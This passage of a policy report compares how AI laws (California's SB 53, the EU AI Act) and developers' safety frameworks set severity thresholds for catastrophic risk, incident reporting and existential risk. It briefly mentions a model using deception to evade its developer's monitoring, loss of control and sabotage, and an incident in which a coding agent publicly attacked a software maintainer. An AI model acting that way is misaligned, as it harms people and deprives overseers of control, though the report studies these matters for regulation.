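A court might decide some of these cases differently, especially those that depend on what oversight is "meaningful". The hospital attack is the most surprising result. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so the hacker's attack would have counted when the threshold was 100 people. It doesn't count under the enacted law, even though it kills 200 people and the threshold is now 50. Lawmakers changed the capability limit for this kind of attack much more by rewriting the list than by lowering the threshold.

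The exclusion for public information could matter for biological weapons. Much of what a virology coach teaches is in textbooks and papers, so a developer might argue that a model that does this coaching adds no catastrophic risk under the statute. The argument is weak for the kind of help that worries Righetti, because a beginner can't use a textbook to get a diagnosis of their own failed experiment.

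### Incidents below the bar

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the threshold for these is much lower. Developers must report loss of control of a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could use to run a copy) if it leads to death or injury.

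The fourth kind of incident is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if it causes no harm, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law therefore sets two severity thresholds for loss of control. It counts as a route to catastrophe only if it threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion, but a single injury is enough to make it an incident. If a model escapes its developer's control and nobody is hurt, the developer has to report it only if the model also used deception of the kind described. The statute doesn't define loss of control, a gap discussed in a later section.

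Earlier drafts required less harm before an incident had to be reported. The July 2025 draft made any theft of model weights reportable, whether or not anyone was hurt, and the September analysis lists the change to "actual" harm among the concessions to opponents. New York's original bill also made theft of weights reportable without an injury, provided the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended version copies California's list but keeps a shorter reporting deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days.

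### Europe's definition without a number

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Such a risk is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models. An epidemic or discrimination by a model that millions of employers use could both qualify. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

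The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply, is more specific about the kinds of harm. It lists four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, harmful manipulation, offensive cyber capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not set a number of deaths for any tier. Companies therefore choose both the severity threshold and how much risk to tolerate, subject to review by the EU's AI Office, whereas California sets the threshold itself and lets companies choose only the tolerance.

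Europe sets a lower threshold for incidents than California does. Under the AI Act, an incident is "serious" if it leads to a single death; serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a chatbot led to one user's death, its developer could have to report it in Europe but not under SB 53, unless the death involved stolen weights, loss of control or a larger catastrophe. The Code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, even if no one has been injured.

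### Federal, British and Chinese levels

American federal law contains higher thresholds. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and an existential risk as the risk of human extinction. But the act only requires the government to assess and plan for such risks, and places no duties on AI developers.

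Federal bills about advanced AI have tended to describe dangerous systems or behaviour instead of setting a minimum number of casualties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up federal testing for dangers such as loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure, with no minimum number of deaths. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, which has not become law, would prohibit superintelligent systems and systems with certain precursor traits. A regulator applying it would not have to forecast how many people a system might kill in a rare disaster, but people would argue instead about whether the system has the listed traits.

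Britain has no equivalent of SB 53. Its National Risk Register, which ministries use to plan for emergencies of all kinds, grades impact on five levels and reserves "catastrophic" for more than 1,000 deaths. An event that killed 51 people, just enough to pass California's threshold, would be "moderate", the middle level. Under China's rules on workplace accidents, in force since 2007, it would be in the top category, "especially serious", which starts at 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or direct losses of 100 million yuan (about $14 million). China uses these categories to decide which level of government investigates an accident, and accidents happen often enough that the top category needs a low threshold. Britain's top threshold is higher because the scale also has to cover pandemics and war.

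### Ten incidents and the problem of cumulative harm

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether reporting rules catch the incidents they should. They built a framework of eight criteria from AI laws and from rules in fields such as public health, finance and aviation, and applied it to ten documented incidents. Each incident could be classed as "escalate" if it called for international coordination, "alert" if sharing information was enough, or "discard".

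| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, gave access to 1.5 million login tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users in large numbers showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
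| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed use of AI | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated news | Escalate |
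| A Russian network seeded the web with disinformation to get it into AI training data | Escalate |

The researchers tested their own framework, and their criticisms of SB 53 and the AI Act come from comparing the legal texts with what they learned. On a plain reading, none of the ten incidents meets SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, although the framework escalated five of them. Some of that gap is deliberate, because a law about catastrophes should ignore most incidents. But the Grok and chatbot cases fall outside the definition because their harm was spread over a very large number of small events.

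At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 of these images an hour. OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of a mental health emergency. For most individual conversations, nobody can say whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot. Both cases counted under the framework only because one of its criteria lets assessors group incidents that share a cause and judge them together. SB 53 has no such provision, since it counts casualties from "a single incident". The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has a similar rule for banks, which must add up computer failures with the same root cause before deciding whether they are serious enough to report.

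Gomez and colleagues are not quite consistent about how these two cases passed. They say the grouped harm was severe enough to escalate, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale. Elsewhere they say neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions, because those descriptions don't fit distress and loss of dignity. So the decision to escalate seems to have rested on the assessors' judgement as much as on the criteria. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently, and ten incidents is a small sample.

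Their other main criticism is of rules that apply only after harm is confirmed. When someone steals a model's weights, the developer may discover the theft within days but will probably never see what the thief does with them. A hospital or police force may see the harm without knowing that a stolen model was involved. If theft is reportable only when it leads to an injury, nobody has all the facts needed to trigger the report, and by the time they emerge it may be too late to act. The World Health Organization avoids this problem with smallpox by requiring even a single case to be reported. Gomez and colleagues quote the theft rule from SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which covers property damage as well as injury. The rule for mandatory reports is narrower and covers only death or bodily injury.

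Grouping doesn't help much either with harms that never stop, such as the effects of chatbots on vulnerable users, because a rule that treats the whole pattern as one incident would be triggered permanently. The researchers propose that regulators instead measure a normal rate of harm and require a report when the rate rises well above it, as banks do with fraud. That would need agreed definitions and continuous data from several companies, which don't yet exist. The proposal would also miss a steady rate of harm, however bad, unless someone had set an absolute limit.

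### The case for a plain number

A large advantage of a numerical threshold is that people outside the company can check it. After an attack, a regulator, a journalist or a court can count the dead and injured. Gomez and colleagues concede that SB 53's figures give "clear trigger points", and they criticise the European wording for lacking them. A developer looking at its own data cannot easily tell when harm to someone's health becomes "serious", or which of many EU laws on fundamental rights its model may have infringed. A company needs a test it can apply quickly, because it has 72 hours or 15 days to report and can be fined for failing to.

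A numerical threshold also limits how far a cautious regulator can widen the definition of catastrophe and how far a reluctant company can narrow it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained to California's legislature that a bill's definition of catastrophic risk "lacks clear and objective thresholds", even though the bill already included figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The group objected to the wording around those figures, such as "materially likely", and to abstract dangers such as a model evading human control. Removing the figures would have made the definition even less clear.

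A precise casualty threshold is much less useful before any harm has occurred. SB 53 defines catastrophic *risk*, so a developer has to judge whether a new model might contribute to more than 50 casualties, and a precise threshold doesn't make that forecast precise. The threshold is most useful in incident reporting, but there California relies mainly on lower triggers of one injury or none.

A law can also set a numerical threshold without the single-incident rule. The July draft of SB 53 combined a plain figure with "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which could have covered a long series of linked frauds or attacks. Restoring those words would address part of the criticism and leave the figure as clear as before. It would not cover the chatbot cases, which involve no scheme, but a catastrophe law may be the wrong place for those. California's separate 2025 law on companion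 chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and applies regardless of how few people are harmed.

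## How severe must a catastrophe be in developers' own policies?

California's law defines a catastrophe but lets each developer decide which capabilities create too much risk of one. Most of the policies in which developers do this set their own severity bars, which range from 50 deaths to threats to humanity's existence. Some companies have changed their severity bars a lot, but have changed the capability thresholds in the same policies much less.

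### OpenAI's two bars

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the worst risks, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The first version, of December 2023, had the same dollar figure but gave no number for deaths, referring only to "many individuals". OpenAI explains in a footnote that it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

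OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI also still uses its *Preparedness Framework*, and warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

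The lower bar resembles California's, but OpenAI's figure covers only deaths, while the statute also counts serious injuries. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and seriously injured about 50. A similar attack today, with expert help from a model, would probably exceed California's bar but fall below OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's definition is open-ended, though, so the company could still treat such an attack as severe.

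If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the second document's severity threshold is 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower in dollars. In the model from the second section, with a fixed tolerance and an α of 1, a 40-fold reduction lowers the capability limit by 5.3 doublings of risk, and a 200-fold reduction lowers it by 7.6. The second document's capability thresholds should therefore be far lower than the first's.

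They are almost the same. The *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, and these correspond to Tiers 2 and 3 of the *Frontier Governance Framework*:

- For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High or Tier 2 if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats. The wording is identical.
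- It reaches Critical or Tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. The wording is again identical.
- For cyberattacks, a model reaches High or Tier 2 if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Tier 2 adds that the help must go to "small organizations".
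- It reaches Critical or Tier 3 if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. There is no real difference in wording.

### Why the thresholds stayed in place

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI never derived its thresholds from the severity figure. The company builds a threat model for each kind of risk and sets the threshold at the capability that would meaningfully advance that risk. It can write a threshold such as "a novice can create a known biological threat" without knowing whether the severity bar is 50 deaths or 2,000. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and also found that threat models generally supply the context for capability thresholds.

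Biology is a poor test of this explanation because nearly every epidemic in Righetti's range would kill more than 2,000 people. A threshold for pandemic viruses could therefore stay the same under either bar, even if OpenAI had derived it from the figure. At the Critical level, OpenAI has millions of deaths in mind, about a thousand times its own higher bar.

Cyberattacks are a better test, because their costs run from almost nothing upwards. The NotPetya attack caused $10 billion of damage, which is ten times the lower bar and a twentieth of the higher one. Far more attackers could cause $1 billion of damage than $200 billion, so a threshold based on the figure should have come down. The only change was the phrase about small organisations, which makes the threshold slightly narrower, if it has any effect.

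OpenAI could also have raised the probability of harm it tolerates by just enough to offset the lower bar. Regulators of industrial hazards similarly accept higher odds for smaller accidents. With an α of 1, OpenAI would have had to accept a 40-fold higher chance of harm at the new death bar and a 200-fold higher chance at the new dollar bar, and the adjustments would have had to leave all four thresholds unchanged. Nobody outside the company can rule this out, because OpenAI doesn't publish a numerical tolerance in either document.

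In the *Preparedness Framework*, the severity bar helps decide which capabilities OpenAI tracks closely, though not where the thresholds go. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the capability. The outcome must also reach the severity bar, have been out of reach with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

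The list in the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation, which the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't track, and gives loss of control its own category. The reason for these changes is probably the EU's Code of Practice rather than a lower severity bar, since the new list has exactly the four risks that the Code requires companies to assess.

Two policies with the same thresholds can also require different responses. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, whatever the model's tier, and doesn't release the model if that risk is above an acceptable level.

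The lower bar could matter at this stage. Suppose a filter blocks most requests for help with weapons, which makes an attack that kills thousands very unlikely. The few requests that get through might still lead to an attack that kills 60 people, so under the lower bar the same model would need a better filter. It isn't clear whether OpenAI applies the bar this way, because it doesn't publish a figure for acceptable risk. The policy with the higher bar is also stricter during development, since the other policy mainly covers models OpenAI has already released outside the company.

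### Anthropic's change from figures to words

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as examples. OpenAI has the same figures in its *Preparedness Framework*. In version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the capability thresholds had no such numbers.

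Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, defines catastrophic risk in words. The term covers the gravest harms that advanced AI could do, such as threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning without adopting any statutory definition, and it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

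Anthropic prefers a much lower bar for legislation. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), a set of proposals for lawmakers, recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's. This is compatible with the higher bar in its own policy, because a law that makes companies publish plans and report incidents can reasonably cover more harms than the few around which a company organises its most expensive precautions. But "catastrophic risk" can mean 51 serious injuries in one Anthropic document and the collapse of global systems in another, so readers need to check which definition each document uses.

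The Responsible Scaling Policy isn't entirely consistent about severity either. One of its thresholds concerns new chemical and biological weapons that could cause events "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2% of humanity. That is thousands of times the 2023 figure. But most governments and institutions survived, so it's debatable whether COVID-19 fundamentally destabilised global systems.

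Another threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic probably means something less severe by "catastrophic" here than elsewhere in the policy, because hardly any chemical weapon would qualify under the other meaning, and the threshold explicitly includes chemical weapons. A third threshold, for sabotage by AI systems, refers to the odds of a later global catastrophe and belongs in the later section on loss of control.

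Anthropic's threshold for known weapons barely changed between the two versions, even though the newer one describes catastrophe in much more extreme terms. In 2025, a model reached the threshold if it significantly helped people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons and use them. In 2026, Anthropic left out nuclear and radiological weapons and added the phrase about catastrophic damage.

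Anthropic's threshold for more advanced weapons did change. In 2025 it covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It now covers a well-funded team (for example, one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs) that could use the model in place of a scarce specialist. Anthropic has in mind a world where only a few hundred people have the necessary expertise. It last revised this threshold in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". This fits the explanation for OpenAI's thresholds, since Anthropic cited a threat model and didn't mention how many people the weapon might kill.

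In 2025, Anthropic expected its upper weapons threshold to require a new, stricter set of safeguards called ASL-4. It now plans to use protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the set it already has for known weapons, and to apply them to more kinds of use. The protections include automated filters, access controls and security measures. Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and recommend ways for governments to detect them early.

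Anthropic recommends more for the whole industry, such as enough security to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but says it cannot commit to this on its own. It argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The more extreme definition of catastrophe hasn't come with a stricter commitment from the company.

### xAI's figures and their removal

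xAI has changed its bar twice in less than a year. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), last updated in August 2025, focused on requests with a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from weapons of mass destruction or from terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) adopted California's definition, which halved the number of people and added serious injuries.

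xAI kept the same test for releasing a model under both its bar of 100 deaths and its bar of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The test was an internal set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones.

That is unsurprising, because the test measured how often the model refused and ignored how useful its answers were. A model that answered 4% of the restricted questions would pass whether its answers were vague or as good as an expert's. An attacker could also ask more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of getting an answer. (Real attempts aren't independent, and the one-in-20 figure was an upper limit.)

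xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June 2026, has no figure for deaths or dollars. xAI also removed the one-in-20 test. The company now assesses the four risks in the EU's Code and releases a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it makes this judgement, but it doesn't list any tiers. The same phrase is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, where the tiers do exist.

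Removing the severity figure probably makes little difference, since California's definition applies to xAI whether or not the company repeats it. Losing the test matters more because, though it was crude, an auditor with access to the questions could have checked whether a model passed, which isn't possible with a standard of "acceptable".

### Companies that describe severity in words

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets a lower capability threshold for "significant" risks and an upper one for "severe" risks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the lower threshold if its help to attackers with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. It reaches the upper threshold if that help adds expected harm "at severe scale".

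Since the attackers are the same at both levels, the main difference is how much harm they can do. This threshold would move if Google changed what it means by "severe", whereas OpenAI's did not move when the figure changed. But the definitions of the two levels contain no numbers. An evaluator using only these definitions couldn't tell whether help with a nerve agent attack that might kill 300 people belonged at the lower or upper level.

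At both levels, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing a model to the public. At the upper level, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, described this approach as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. Google hasn't set a lower level for cyberattacks, so a model that increases the likelihood of cyberattacks that are significant but not severe reaches no threshold in this policy. Google's other safety rules may still apply.

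Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its *Frontier AI Framework* in April 2026, covers "severe, large-scale outcomes" from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The most important change to the capability limit is that a model now counts as dangerous if it would "substantially contribute" to one of Meta's threat scenarios, whereas the earlier policy required that it would "uniquely enable" one.

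Under the old wording, Meta could have argued that a model wasn't dangerous because a rival's model offered the same help, but the new wording makes that argument much weaker. Meta may therefore have lowered its capability limit considerably, even if the harms on its list are just as severe as before.

Meta also changed its planned response to a model that reaches the critical threshold. It had promised to stop development if it couldn't mitigate the risk. In the corresponding sentence of the new policy, Meta no longer mentions stopping and refers only to a table of measures. Elsewhere in the policy, Meta says it would develop or deploy such a model once safeguards are in place and validated, so the practical difference may be small.

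Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers threats to national security and "at-scale public safety risks". Microsoft rates each capability as a low, medium, high or critical risk. If a model is rated high or critical, the company must add safeguards until the rating falls to medium or low, and must pause development and deployment if it can't. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it thinks they allow more flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still developing.

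Microsoft revised its policy in February 2026, after California, New York and the EU had introduced their rules. The revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list of risks, but set no threshold in deaths or dollars. The thresholds for weapons are the same as those METR quoted from the previous version. As with OpenAI, the new rules seem to have affected which risks the company lists more than the thresholds it sets.

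Amazon's wording is similar to Microsoft's. In the policy METR quotes, Amazon's critical thresholds describe capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". If a model crosses one, the development team has to apply appropriate safeguards.

### The definitions side by side

| Policy | Date | Deaths | Dollars | Permanence clause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy | Safeguards before release at High; halt to development at Critical until safeguards are specified |
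| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | More than 50 | $1 billion | None | No release if remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | None | No training or release without adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | No general figure; COVID-19 as the benchmark for new weapons | None | Only in the sabotage threshold | ASL-3 protections or stronger for weapons; published risk reports |
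| xAI | August 2025 | More than 100 | Over $1 billion | None | Extra safeguards on dangerous requests; release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
| xAI | December 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | None | Same as in August |
| xAI | June 2026 | None | None | None | Release only if xAI judges the risk acceptable |
| Google | April 2026 | "Significant" or "severe" harm | Same words | None in the two levels | Risk assessment at both levels; safety case at the upper one |
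| Meta | April 2026 | "Severe, large-scale outcomes" | Same words | Not in the general description | Safeguards in place and validated before deployment |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | "At-scale public safety risks" | None | None | Safeguards until the rating is medium or low; otherwise a pause |
| Amazon, as quoted by METR | December 2025 | "Severe public safety risks" | None | Not in the quoted wording | Appropriate safeguards |

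Despite these differences, the companies describe their main threshold for biological weapons in similar terms. OpenAI's refers to people with a basic technical background, Anthropic's to people with something like an undergraduate science degree, and Microsoft's to medium-skilled people with a scientific or technical education. METR also quotes the smaller developers Magic and G42, whose thresholds refer to a "non-expert" and to someone with only introductory biology. This much agreement would be surprising if each company had derived its threshold from its own severity bar.

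The companies' agreement isn't strong evidence that the threshold is right, because they borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's policy influenced its five criteria and that some of its safety reports parallel Anthropic's. Several companies also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on these policies. They may all have started with the same threat model, in which an amateur uses a chatbot to cause harm.

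Similarly worded policies can also differ, especially in what they compare a model with. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's 2025 policy used the online resources available in 2023. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools available now, including models that anybody can download. If a free model as good as the virology coach were already available, a new model with the same skill would still offer a great deal compared with the tools of 2021, but Microsoft might conclude that it added very little. Microsoft's capability limit can therefore rise as other companies release better models, even if the severity bar stays the same.

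The burden of proof also matters. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic had a similar rule in 2025 for models it couldn't show were sufficiently below a threshold. Under such a rule, stronger safeguards apply before a model reaches the stated capability, and a company with poor tests would have to add them earlier than a company with good tests, even if both had the same severity bar and threshold.

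### Dollars per death

A policy with one figure for deaths and another for money implies an exchange rate between them. On the lowest reading of the *Preparedness Framework*, the rate is $100 million per death ($200 billion divided by 2,000 deaths), though the wording is loose enough to allow anything from about $20 million to $450 million. Anthropic's 2023 figures give the same result. The rate is $20 million in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and $10 million in xAI's policy of August 2025. After xAI adopted California's definition, its rate became $20 million per person killed or seriously injured.

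This implied rate shows which half of the definition a disaster will reach first, not the value that a company puts on a life. A disaster that does more damage per death than the rate reaches the dollar bar first, and one that does less reaches the death bar first. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024, a little under $1 million for each of the excess deaths mentioned earlier. A slowly growing pandemic with the same ratio would reach the death bar first under every policy that has both figures. Most cyberattacks kill nobody, so only the dollar bar matters for them.

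A high rate of dollars per death therefore makes a policy less sensitive to cyberattacks than to biological attacks. The rate fell fivefold between OpenAI's two documents because the company lowered its dollar bar five times as much as its death bar. On paper, cyberattacks now count for much more relative to biological attacks, but the cyber thresholds don't reflect this change.

The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at a little over $13 million, which is close to xAI's original rate but far below the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. At the department's rate, 2,000 deaths would correspond to about $26 billion, and $200 billion would correspond to roughly 15,000 deaths. OpenAI might have good reasons for a higher rate. People can recover from financial losses but not from death, and very large financial losses happen without AI. But OpenAI doesn't give these or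 any other reasons for its two figures.

More likely, nobody calculated the rates. California's legislators halved the number of casualties but left the $1 billion unchanged, which doubled the implied rate, and xAI's rate doubled when it copied the law. Other severity scales imply very different rates. The top level of the scale in the MIT FutureTech survey starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. China's top category for workplace accidents implies about $500,000 per death. The highest and lowest of these rates differ by a factor of 1,000.

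The rates are also hard to compare because the *Preparedness Framework* counts economic damage, which would include lost output, while California's definition counts damage to or loss of property. A week-long failure of a country's payment system could cost businesses tens of billions of dollars without damaging much property. The comparison also depends on how injuries are counted. If an attack seriously injures four people for every person it kills, it reaches 50 casualties with ten deaths. California's $1 billion then corresponds to $100 million per death, the same as in the *Preparedness Framework*.

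## What changes when the bar is civilisational collapse or extinction?

A disaster could exceed the severity bars in California's law and OpenAI's policies and still leave most of the world's people and institutions unharmed. Researchers who study global risks usually set the bar much higher, at the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. A war that kills 99% of people has almost the same death toll as one that kills everyone, but some philosophers think the survival of the last 1% matters more than all the deaths before it. This is a reason to lower the capability limit for extinction. However, the last survivors may be very hard to kill, which raises the limit because an AI system would need to be more capable to kill them.

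### What counts as a global or existential catastrophe

The best-known figures come from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a Future of Humanity Institute web page introducing a 2008 book of the same name. The book's editors, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, consider 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage too little for a global catastrophe, and 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage enough, even if some region escapes unharmed. They saw no need to choose a cut-off within this thousandfold range. Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths from an AI-assisted epidemic falls inside it.

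Later writers have mostly set the threshold at or above the upper figures. Seth Baum (2009), in a review of the book, uses roughly those figures as the definition, and COVID-19 meets both. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, has set the bar much higher, at the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people today.

The American Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 sets no numerical threshold for severity. Besides defining global catastrophic and existential risk, the U.S. Code has a combined category for threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significant harm to civilisation. Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies. A long power grid failure might therefore qualify even if it didn't kill millions. The category also sets no acceptable level of probability, since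 it covers threats "with varying likelihood".

Existential risk differs because it depends on permanence. In 2002 Bostrom defined it as a risk that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as endurable, since humanity could recover. His 2013 definition specifies that the extinction must be premature. Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that this word is needed because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only when the universe runs down.

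Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. If a million people survived and their descendants remained subsistence farmers forever, that would be existential under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions but not under the American act's.

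A rule with an existential bar has to rely entirely on forecasts, because neither version can serve as a trigger after the event, as California's threshold of 50 casualties can. Nobody would be left to confirm an extinction, and it might take thousands of years to find out that a collapse was permanent.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

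Parfit's reason was that, if humanity survives, everything so far may be a tiny fraction of its history. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will be habitable for perhaps another billion years. He thought this should persuade people who want as much happiness as possible, and also those who care more about science, art and moral progress, since these might go much further than they have.

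Parfit was right that most people disagree with him. In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a version of his question to members of the public, and only about a quarter agreed with him. When the researchers told participants that survivors would go on to have a very long and very good future, about three-quarters did. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about what would happen after the war rather than how much the future is worth.

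Parfit's conclusion holds only if future lives or achievements matter a lot, the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people would have a good chance of recovering, and the future would be long if they did. Critics have disputed each of these assumptions.

The oldest objection comes from *person-affecting views*, on which an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody. On these views, extinction doesn't harm future people, because they never exist. The difference between Parfit's two wars is then just the last 1% of deaths, and the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times larger. The main difficulty for these views is a puzzle that Parfit made famous. A reckless energy policy might ruin the lives of people in 300 years while changing who is born. Those people couldn't complain that they would have been better off without the policy, since they wouldn't have existed,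 yet the policy still seems wrong.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, accept that future people may matter but argue that governments can justify preventing catastrophes without counting them. They think the argument from future generations implies that governments should reduce existential risk even if it requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which a democratic government couldn't adopt as policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already makes a strong case for prevention. At the US Department of Transportation's value of about $13 million per death prevented, the deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would be valued at $4.4 quadrillion. Lowering the chance of that by one in 1,000 would be worth $4.4 trillion.

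If only present deaths count, and they all count equally, the tolerance for a catastrophe should tighten in proportion to the number of deaths, as on the British line for industrial accidents. Extinction then gets a very strict tolerance because it would kill eight billion people, but going from 99% of people killed to 100% tightens the tolerance only in proportion to the added deaths.

### How long is the future?

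The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned the assumption of a long future. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he starts from a simple model in which humanity faces the same chance *r* of extinction in every century, and each century it survives has value *v*. The expected value of the future is then

v · (1 − r)/r

This is only four centuries' worth of value if *r* is 20%, but 99 centuries' worth if *r* is 1%. So someone who thinks extinction is very likely should also think less is at stake, because even if humanity survived this time, it would probably die out soon afterwards.

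The model also implies that removing all the extinction risk in one century is worth exactly *v*, whatever *r* is, because it means a chance *r* of saving a future worth *v/r*. That would still justify a great deal of effort, but it is far below the astronomical values that usually appear in arguments about extinction.

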